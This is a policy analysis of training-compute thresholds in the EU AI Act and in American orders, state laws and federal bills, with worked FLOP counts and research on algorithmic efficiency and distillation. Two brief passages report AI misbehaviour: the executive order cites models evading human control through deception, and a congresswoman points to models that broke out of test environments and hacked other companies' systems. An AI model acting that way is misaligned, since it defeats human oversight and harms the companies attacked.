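Some people wanted a lower threshold. The day after the deal, the law professor Hacker (2023) objected that "even 10^24 FLOP models" had safety and cybersecurity risks too serious for self-regulation. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered Google's PaLM, at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but not GPT-3.

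The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) had advised on the Act since 2020, but it began its technical study of the chapter on general-purpose models only after the December deal. The study concluded that more scientific work was needed. The published analysis came after the threshold was set, though there may have been earlier, unpublished advice.

### What developers have to count

Recital 111 covers computation used in all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A legal analysis, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), concludes from this wording that fine-tuning probably counts towards the threshold.

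The Commission's guidelines turn the recital into a general rule to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. They also settle some specific cases.

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Any training that updates the model's parameters | yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples thrown away | yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters went into this one | yes |
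| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | no |
| Testing the finished model | no |
| Research that helps only by teaching the staff something | no |
| Training a larger model from which this one learned (distillation) | no |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | no |

Some of these exclusions weaken the link between compute and capability. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses its outputs to train a small one with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The small model may gain much of the large one's capability, but the large model's training compute doesn't count towards the small model's total. Excluding research has a similar effect, because a developer can use a lot of compute to find a better training method and then count only the smaller run that uses it. Both exclusions have practical reasons, since it would be hard to divide the compute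 used for one discovery among all the models that benefit from it.

The count can also be too high. Erben and colleagues point out that when a developer merges two separately trained models, the merged model's compute is the sum of the two, but its capabilities don't increase in proportion.

The Commission lets developers estimate training compute from either the hardware or the model's design, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. A developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. Erben and colleagues had recommended requiring both methods and taking the geometric mean, so that a large gap between the two estimates would reveal mistakes or undercounting.

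Developers have to estimate compute before the main pretraining run and then track it for as long as the model is in use. This goes a little further than recital 111, which covers only computation before deployment.

### A published count: Thomson

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, applied the hardware method to a model that the information company Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work. They trained it on Nvidia B200 chips, with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second. For the longest stage, the sum is

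128 chips × 1,021,968 seconds × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.85 ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP

where 0.85 is the utilisation. The other stages work the same way:

| Stage | Chips | Days | Utilisation | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining | 128 | 11.8 | 85% | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Training on preferred answers | 64 | 0.7 | 66% | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 208 | 2.7 | 35% | 3.8 × 10^22 |
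| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 224 | 5.7 | 56% | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Other models scoring the answers | 32 | 8.4 | 35–56% | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Total | | | | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A count of pretraining alone would have left out reinforcement learning and the associated scoring, which made up 44% of the total.

The utilisation figures are the weakest part of the estimate. The researchers took them from training a smaller version of the model, and the 85% figure is far above the 20–60% that Erben and colleagues give as the usual range. At a uniform 30%, the total would be about 2.1 × 10^23, less than half the estimate. The legal result would be the same even if every chip had run at peak speed throughout, because the total would then have been 7.1 × 10^23, a fourteenth of the threshold.

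A larger gap is that the total covers only Thomson Reuters's own training. The company started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, and the guidelines require developers to include the compute behind any parameters they build on. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion parameters per token, so by the formula 6ND, the combined total would exceed 10^25 only if Qwen3.5-397B had been trained on more than about 94 trillion tokens. The most heavily trained models in the Commission's examples used 36 trillion. Thomson is therefore probably below the threshold even with the base model included, though not by as much as the published figure suggests.

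Under a different rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if, by the Commission's rough test, the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Thomson Reuters's further training of Qwen3.5-397B would fall below that threshold if the original model had trained on more than about 14 trillion tokens. If a company can't find out or estimate the original compute, and the original model isn't in the systemic-risk class, the threshold is instead a third of 10^23 FLOP. Thomson Reuters's training used about 14 times that amount.

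Chen and colleagues conclude that the stricter rules don't apply to the model because its compute is well below 10^25 FLOP. *EngGPT2* (2026) makes the same argument about a model trained with 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Both treat the presumption as the legal test, but a total below 10^25 FLOP means only that the Commission can't presume high-impact capabilities. The model could still have them.

Thomson averaged 78.5% on its developers' own set of benchmarks, against 73.0% for the Qwen model it started from and 79.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. But many of those benchmarks test legal work, and on coding Thomson scored 39.9% to Opus's 57.4%. The Act doesn't specify which capabilities a model has to match, so a specialised model like Thomson could look advanced or ordinary depending on the tests used.

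### The threshold since the Act took effect

The JRC assembled 15 outside experts, who produced six studies between September 2024 and June 2025. One examined compute, and the others covered subjects such as identifying high-impact capabilities directly and using a model's reach as a criterion. In the compute study, Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 because of the number of models the current one would catch, including older ones that "likely do not pose systemic risks". They also warned that pretraining compute had become less correlated with capability as developers relied more on later training and on reasoning at the time of use.

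Policymakers must decide whether the compute threshold should rise with the largest training runs or fall as training methods improve. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising it, because the definition compares models with the most advanced ones. Article 51(3) is less clear, since it lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to change the threshold without specifying whether to raise or lower it.

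CERRE, a Brussels think tank, warns in *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* that rules based on training compute could favour particular technologies and business models, and may not reliably reflect the level of risk.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses, added prohibitions and gave the Commission's AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The official text of Article 51 as of 27 July 2026 still has the 10^25 figure and shows no sign of an amendment.

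The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. There is no known published decision on a developer's attempt to rebut the presumption, so nobody outside the Commission knows how much evidence that would take.

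There is also no reliable public count of the models now above 10^25 FLOP. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A complete list would show how many companies the threshold now covers beyond the handful it was meant to cover.

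## What the American texts say: Executive Order 14110, SB 1047 and their successors

Most American texts set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. In the EU, a developer can try to show that a model above the threshold isn't among the most capable. But American legislators have mostly written the number into the definition of a regulated model, so their rules apply to any general-purpose model above it, whatever the model can do.

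### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 described the models it covered in two ways. The first, the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in section 3(k), was mainly about abilities. A model had to have tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets, and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse.

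A definition like this is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet, and the order required reports on planned models too. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models' parameters, and the results of safety tests. Section 4.2(b) instructed the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for this reporting and update them regularly. Until then, the duty applied to:

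- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second and network links above 100 gigabits per second.

The figures cover integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer couldn't escape them by training with whole numbers.

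The interim rule made section 3(k) less important than it seems. In practice, companies had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations but not language models below that threshold, regardless of whether the models had dangerous abilities.

The biology figure is a thousand times lower than the general one. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the biology figure but a hundredth of the general one. Even the first American text therefore did not treat the same number of operations as equally dangerous in every kind of model.

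The cluster figure is consistent with the general one. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At 40% utilisation, it would take about a month.

A separate rule in section 4.2(c) concerned foreign customers of American cloud companies. It treated a model as potentially useful for cyberattacks if training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a single cluster of this kind. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, Harned points out that developers were learning to spread training across several sites, which could put a model outside the rule. Spreading out the training did not avoid the reporting rule for models, which depended only on the total number of operations.

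### Why 10^26

The order doesn't explain the figure or mention scaling laws or loss. One clue to why the figure was chosen is that no known model had crossed the threshold, so the rule would apply first to the next generation of models.

That fits the reasoning in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had used 10^26 as an example three months earlier and estimated that such a run would cost around $100 million or more. Harned reports a similar estimate of $70–100 million from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A company that spends this much can easily afford to file a report. But no public record shows whether the drafters took the number from that paper, worked backwards from the cost, or wanted a round figure above GPT-4.

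Commentators supplied the scientific argument afterwards, and not always carefully. Harned introduces the thresholds by saying that scaling laws show how much compute and data a model of a given size needs for optimal training. Scaling laws of that kind concern efficient training rather than capability, yet Harned then calls the models that regulators want to single out "especially capable".

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports and kept the order's interim threshold of 10^26 operations for models. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then California's legislature had already copied the interim threshold.

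### SB 1047's changing definition

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final version would have required developers of "covered models" to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from weapons, or cyberattacks that cause at least $500 million of damage. The definition of a covered model changed a great deal between the first version and the last.

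| Version | Compute | What else the definition contained |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | more than 10^26 | *or* performance similar to that of a model trained with 10^26 in 2024 |
| From June 2024 | more than 10^26 | *and* a training cost above $100 million |
| Final, August 2024 | more than 10^26 | *and* a cost above $100 million, with a separate line for fine-tuning |

The early wording tried to address a known weakness of any fixed compute threshold, which is that better training methods let developers do more with the same compute. If methods became three times as efficient every year, the performance that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2025, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2027. The early bill would have continued to cover models with that performance, so a model trained in 2027 with a twenty-fifth of the original compute could still have been covered.

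This clause also comes closer to scaling-law reasoning than anything else in these texts. It assumed that an amount of compute, in a given year, corresponds to a level of performance on common benchmarks. By naming the year, the drafters also conceded that this correspondence changes over time.

The clause would have been very difficult to apply. In early 2024 no known model had used 10^26 operations, so developers would have had to compare their models with one that nobody had tested, and to do so before training, when benchmark forecasts are least reliable. The February text covered a model even if it fell short on one benchmark, provided its general capability was similar. That made it harder to evade the law by doing badly on a single test, but left developers with less certainty.

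The clause was also a political problem, because as training became cheaper it would have covered start-ups and eventually universities, and both were already complaining that the bill might apply to them. Wiener's June amendments dropped the clause and added the cost test, and he told start-ups that the bill would apply only to models costing more than $100 million to train.

The replacement moves the threshold in the opposite direction. In Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which would be the effective threshold. If the price of compute halved, the threshold would rise to about 2.9 × 10^26. Over time, the early bill would have covered smaller training runs, but the amended bill would have covered only larger ones, even though models trained with a given amount of compute were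 becoming more capable.

The amended SB 1047 required a model to meet both the compute test and the cost test, though Harned describes them as alternatives. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations and cost $120 million would meet only the cost test, so it would count under Harned's description but not under the bill. Developers had to calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips couldn't report a lower figure.

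A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have created a new covered model, and taken on the duties for it, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. Otherwise, the original developer would have stayed responsible for the modified version. The compute threshold is 30% of 10^26, close to the one-third rule that the European Commission later adopted. But the Commission's threshold depends on the original model's compute, and California's was fixed, so for an original model trained with 10^27 operations it would have been only 3% of the original compute.

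From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figures. The $100 million would have changed only with inflation.

### The objections and the veto

Supporters of SB 1047 argued that the largest developers had already promised to test their models for serious dangers, and that the bill would make those promises binding. Many opponents rejected the idea of regulating models at all. Andrew Ng, for example, thought lawmakers should regulate harmful applications, not the general-purpose technology. Developers of open models worried about being held responsible for what other people did with their models.

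Some objections concerned compute itself. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers combined six openly available language models, which improved on one another's answers. Each was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but the combination beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of how well people would like a model's answers. This is a fair warning that a system can be better than any of the models inside it. But GPT-4o was probably also trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and how well people like a model's answers is poor evidence of whether it has dangerous abilities. The experiment therefore didn't show that small models could match those the bill was meant to cover.

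Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether people used the model in high-risk settings.

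Small models can be dangerous too. MegaSyn, the drug-design program that proposed known chemical weapons, needed far fewer than 10^26 operations. But that is a reason to add rules for such models, as the executive order had done for biology, rather than to have none for large ones. Newsom's objection is also hard to reconcile with the complaints from industry, because start-ups wanted the law to cover fewer models, and a law that covered every dangerous model regardless of size would cover more.

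Wiener replied that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology without binding restrictions. The essay in Transformer that autumn made a more technical argument, that new general abilities tend to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Neither reply addresses specialised models, which a single compute threshold can't do much about.

Newsom's request for evidence was better justified. In his veto message, he called for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and SB 1047's threshold was not based on one. Nobody had measured at what point between 10^25 and 10^27 operations models become able to cause the harms listed in the bill.

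### California, New York and Illinois

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to produce that analysis. Their final report, published in June 2025, favoured compute over other measures of what a model costs to build, but recommended combining it with other metrics for most purposes. A July press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents SB 53 as based on the group's recommendations. It quotes the report's warning that developers' own tests, which are more direct evidence than scaling laws, showed "concerning capability jumps".

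SB 53 kept the compute threshold from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether later training counted. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no cost test and no separate compute threshold for fine-tuning.

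How much a company must do depends on its revenue. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report on it and disclose serious safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Revenue measures a company's ability to handle the paperwork rather than the danger its models pose, and a laboratory with billions from investors but little revenue would escape the heavier duties.

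The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. An earlier version set the revenue threshold at $100 million, covered some foundation models below the compute threshold, and let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer. Legislators removed or weakened all three provisions in response to opposition. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In the law's findings, legislators partly conceded the objection from 2024 by acknowledging that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

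SB 53 provides for a yearly review rather than a power to change the threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and it must prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Those criteria favour compute over test scores. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still lists which companies the rules should cover as a choice California has to make. Some people now want a threshold of 10^25.

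New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million, much like SB 1047. It also covered models distilled from such models, if their compute cost more than $5 million. Harned had warned that companies could use distillation to get around a compute threshold, and the EU's way of counting compute does not prevent this. The legislature later agreed on amendments with Governor Kathy Hochul that matched New York's company test to California's $500 million threshold.

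Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together as requiring transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and all three use 10^26 in their definitions. A shared threshold makes compliance easier, but it isn't independent evidence for the number, because the states took it from each other and originally from an interim rule that no longer exists.

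### The bills in Congress

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also used a compute threshold in their bill for a federal testing programme, which would have relied on compute alone. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could suggest a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The threshold could therefore easily stay in place for years after it had stopped making sense.

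Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would define frontier models by a combination of computing power, computing cost, evaluation performance, revenue and research spending. Including evaluations would put a capability test back into the definition, as in section 3(k) of the executive order and the early version of SB 1047. The other bills have mostly left capability out of the definition and added a financial test to the compute threshold.

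Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that its main definitions largely match those in the state laws, including the 10^26 compute threshold. But the draft set a minimum revenue even for an ordinary "frontier developer", so a company with little income could train a model of any size without being covered. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the revenue threshold for large developers as $500 million.

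In July the two representatives turned part of this draft into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It keeps the 10^26 threshold and, like SB 53, includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. It drops the minimum revenue for frontier developers and sorts companies into three tiers by their revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years.

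| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum | reports on new models and serious incidents |
| Large | above $50 million | at least $1 billion | published safety framework, yearly audit |
| Very large | above $5 billion | at least $10 billion | ongoing assessment by a licensed outside body |

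The spending test follows scale more closely than California's revenue test. A company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would be "large" under the federal bill but not in California. The federal bill still misses companies without customers, because a developer has to pass both a revenue test and the spending test. A developer that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

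In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models". Its definitions identify the developers directly, by money, and the models only by compute. Large developers must then set risk thresholds, test whether each frontier model has an ability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and use the results when deciding whether to release the model or use it internally. This use of compute to select models for testing is close to the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommended.

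The bill is less consistent about how the threshold should change. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review it at least every two years and try to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't. The Under Secretary would have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but could only raise the threshold. If by 2028 developers could use 2 × 10^25 operations to build a model as dangerous as a 10^26 model from 2026, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover the new model. The executive order and SB 1047 had let officials move the threshold either way.

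The bill's reliance on compute matters most for its emergency power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. But because the bill defines frontier models by compute, the Secretary couldn't use this power on a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if tests had shown it to be dangerous. Missing such a model is a more serious error here than when the threshold only decides who must file paperwork. The July bill would also have blocked states from imposing their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, so states could not have used those rules to cover the models it missed.

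*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious federal proposals as of early December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the testing of advanced models and would allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's definition would still apply whatever figure Congress chose.

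MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER all rely more on direct tests than Executive Order 14110 did. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally, and would hold the models to federal safety standards. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards and, like MONITOR, would leave the assessments to independent organisations.

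Under SAFE, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training compute is an obvious input. In American texts so far, it has determined which models are examined, whereas a limit would restrict how much compute a developer could use. Such a limit would need much better evidence of how compute turns into capability than a reporting rule does, because a mistaken limit would harm developers far more than an unnecessary report.

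Predictions about what future models might do are no longer the sponsors' main argument. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs points to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Schiff's release, carried by Targeted News Service, still relies on the older assumption that more capable models are more dangerous. It describes its subject as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development".

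Any compute threshold that Congress writes into these bills could be well below the frontier by the time it applies. Hashim and colleagues report that most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be about eleven times greater by then, and a threshold set at the frontier when the bill passed would be less than a tenth of it.

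## Algorithmic progress: the same compute buys more each year

A scaling law predicts what happens when a developer keeps the same training recipe and adds compute. A compute threshold stays at a set number of FLOP while developers improve their recipes, so models trained just below it become more capable every year.

Algorithmic progress includes better model designs, training settings and data. Researchers measure it by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same performance.

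### How fast the requirement falls

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a performance target and track the least compute needed to reach it over time. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) at OpenAI chose the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. By 2019, developers could match it with 44 times less compute, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

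Language models rarely aim at a common target, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) took a statistical route in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected the results of models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text-prediction tests and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula that includes the date. In simplified form it is

L = E + A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β

where t is time in years, and g and h are the rates at which better methods make parameters and training tokens more effective. If g were 0.5, one parameter would do the work of about 2.7 after two years.

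Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 27 months (3.32 halvings), so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match one trained 27 months earlier with 10^26.

| Halving time | Efficiency gain per year | Time for 10^25 to match an earlier 10^26 |
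|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 17 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 47 months |

This range matters a lot to legislators because a threshold could be out of date in a year and a half or last almost four years.

These figures concern loss on encyclopedia and newspaper text, not skill at tasks, and they leave out most of what post-training adds. Ho and Denain's later work on combining benchmarks into one index estimated somewhat faster algorithmic progress than the 2024 figure, but was broadly consistent with it. Patel and Han's small experiments point to slower progress. If their gains from data and from models multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025, which means the compute needed for the same result halved every 13 months.

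### Gains that grow with scale

All of these estimates assume that an improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate, based on Ho's work, that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

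Experiments on small models removed important innovations and measured how much efficiency was lost without each one. Together, these innovations explained a gain of less than 10 times. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of 10, so the total stayed below 100, far short of a 22,000-fold gain.

The researchers then trained LSTMs, the older type of network, and transformers at several scales. The transformers' loss fell more steeply as compute grew, so their advantage, which was small in small models, increased with model size. When the researchers extrapolated to the size of frontier models, the known innovations accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, and the switch from LSTMs to transformers supplied most of it.

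Suppose, for illustration, that an old and a new method reach the same loss at 10^17 FLOP, and that loss then falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.05 for the old method and 0.06 for the new one.

| Compute used with the new method (FLOP) | Compute the old method would need (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 10^17 | none |
| 10^19 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 2.5 times |
| 10^21 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 6.3 times |
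| 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 16 times |
| 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^26 | 40 times |

There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress. Over the eleven years that Gundlach and colleagues studied, a 100-fold efficiency gain would mean that the compute needed for the same performance halved about every 20 months, and a 6,930-fold gain would mean that it halved about every 10. Developers of small models have probably seen the slower rate and frontier developers the faster one.

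This partly supports Sastry and colleagues, who wrote without citing a source that better designs have steeper scaling laws. That was true of the transformer, but Gundlach and colleagues found little difference in steepness for many other innovations, which agrees with what Hestness reported in 2017.

The eight-month figure is also an unreliable forecast because it includes the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which developers can't repeat. Progress since 2023 could be slower for that reason, or faster if someone has found another change of the same kind and kept it secret.

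### Effective compute

The obvious fix is to regulate effective compute, which is the training compute an older method would need to reach the same performance. In the last row of the table, a developer uses 10^25 FLOP, but the effective compute is 4 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold set in effective compute would stay at the same level of capability however much methods improved.

Some companies have used effective compute internally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) called for new safety tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for them whenever it doubled. A company can do this because it has its own previous model to compare with. If its estimate is wrong, it runs its tests a little early or a little late.

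A law based on effective compute would have to specify the older method used for comparison, and everyone would have to be able to reproduce that method. It would also have to specify the measure of performance, because adding good computer code to the training data could greatly raise a model's effective compute on programming without changing it on chemistry.

The gain from better algorithms is even harder to measure when it grows with scale. In the invented example, a regulator who measured it with cheap runs at 10^19 FLOP would find a gain of 2.5 times. Applying that figure to a run of 10^25 FLOP would understate the run's effective compute by a factor of 16. To measure the gain at full scale, someone would have to train a frontier model with an obsolete method just for comparison, and nobody would pay for that.

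Measuring effective compute also gives up most of the practical advantages of measuring raw compute. A cloud company can confirm a FLOP count, but it can't confirm effective compute without knowing the training recipe, one of developers' most closely guarded secrets. The performance clause that California's legislators dropped from SB 1047 was in substance an effective-compute test.

Legislators could instead lower the threshold by a fixed percentage each year. This is easy to apply, but the result depends heavily on the rate they choose. After two years, a threshold that began at 10^26 would fall to 3.0 × 10^25 if it halved every 14 months, 1.3 × 10^25 if it halved every eight months, and 3.6 × 10^24 if it halved every five.

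### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of a large model, the teacher. The student benefits directly from the compute spent on the teacher, even if the teacher belongs to another developer.

In ordinary pretraining, a model sees only the token that actually came next. A teacher can supply a probability for every token that might have come next. Take the words "She put the cup on the". The original text continues with "table", but the teacher might give 60% to "table", 20% to "shelf" and 10% to "counter". The student learns from one example that all three are sensible, which it would otherwise have to work out from many separate sentences. Its loss for that token becomes

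−Σ q × ln p

where q is the teacher's probability for a token, p is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the developer can't see the teacher's probabilities, as with most commercial models, it can still train the student on text that the teacher wrote.

DeepSeek did this with its R1 model in early 2025. The company fine-tuned small open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. One of the resulting models, with 7 billion parameters, solved 55.5% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, where OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o had solved 9.3%.

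The extra training took little compute. Assuming a generous 10,000 tokens per example and two passes through the data, the formula 6ND gives 6.7 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about a thousandth of the compute Alibaba used to train its general 7-billion-parameter model of the time on 18 trillion tokens.

A student model's own FLOP count is a poor measure of what it can do on the subjects a teacher model taught it, yet the EU's guidelines leave the teacher's training out of the student's total.

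Distillation requires a capable teacher model, which someone has to train first. If that model is above the threshold and its developer has tested it, the regulator knows roughly what its students might learn. This is less reassuring when the teacher is abroad or when the students lose its safeguards.

### Hooker's objection and the reply

Hooker's 2024 paper cites better data, fine-tuning, distillation and tool use as reasons to think that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. On this view, a fixed threshold depends on a relationship that nobody can expect to last.

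One of the paper's examples is Falcon 180B, an open model from Abu Dhabi that much smaller models soon outperformed, including Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The gap in parameters is dramatic but overstates the gap in compute, because Meta trained its model on far more text:

- Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP
- Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

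Meta's model had 22 times fewer parameters but took only about five times less compute to train. The two models came out about seven months apart, so a fivefold reduction is still more than the eight-month halving time would predict. Algorithmic progress may be steady on average, but individual developers can be well ahead of or behind that average.

Hooker would still use compute, but with thresholds that change with the models released each year, for example by covering only a top percentage of them. Hooker also recommends an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

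Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms make a fixed compute threshold less effective over time, but they think it can still work as a first filter. They argue that the change is gradual, so regulators have time to update the threshold. They also argue that the largest training runs still tend to produce new abilities first, even when smaller runs can reproduce old ones.

The second part of that reply depends more on institutions than on technology, because regulators may have enough time to act but lack the power. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, and California's yearly review can only produce a recommendation.

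*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of a better algorithm. More developers can reach a given capability, and developers who already have a lot of compute can get further than before. If a method makes compute three times as effective, a developer with 10^25 FLOP gets what used to take 3 × 10^25, and one with 10^26 gets what used to take 3 × 10^26, so the leader keeps the same tenfold advantage. If the gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, the leader pulls further ahead.

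Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in language models to growth in compute and the rest to algorithms, which fits this argument. But it assumes everyone has access to roughly the same methods. A company with better methods than its rivals could reach new abilities first with a smaller training run.

### Frontier models under 10^26

That seems to have happened by 2026. On 4 December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. McCandlish also co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper, so he is unlikely to be a sceptic of scaling.

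The statement poses a problem for California's SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model could be among the best in the world and fall outside that definition. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, at least five times the compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. Ranking those models by training compute would put Grok 4 well above newer models that advanced the state of the art.

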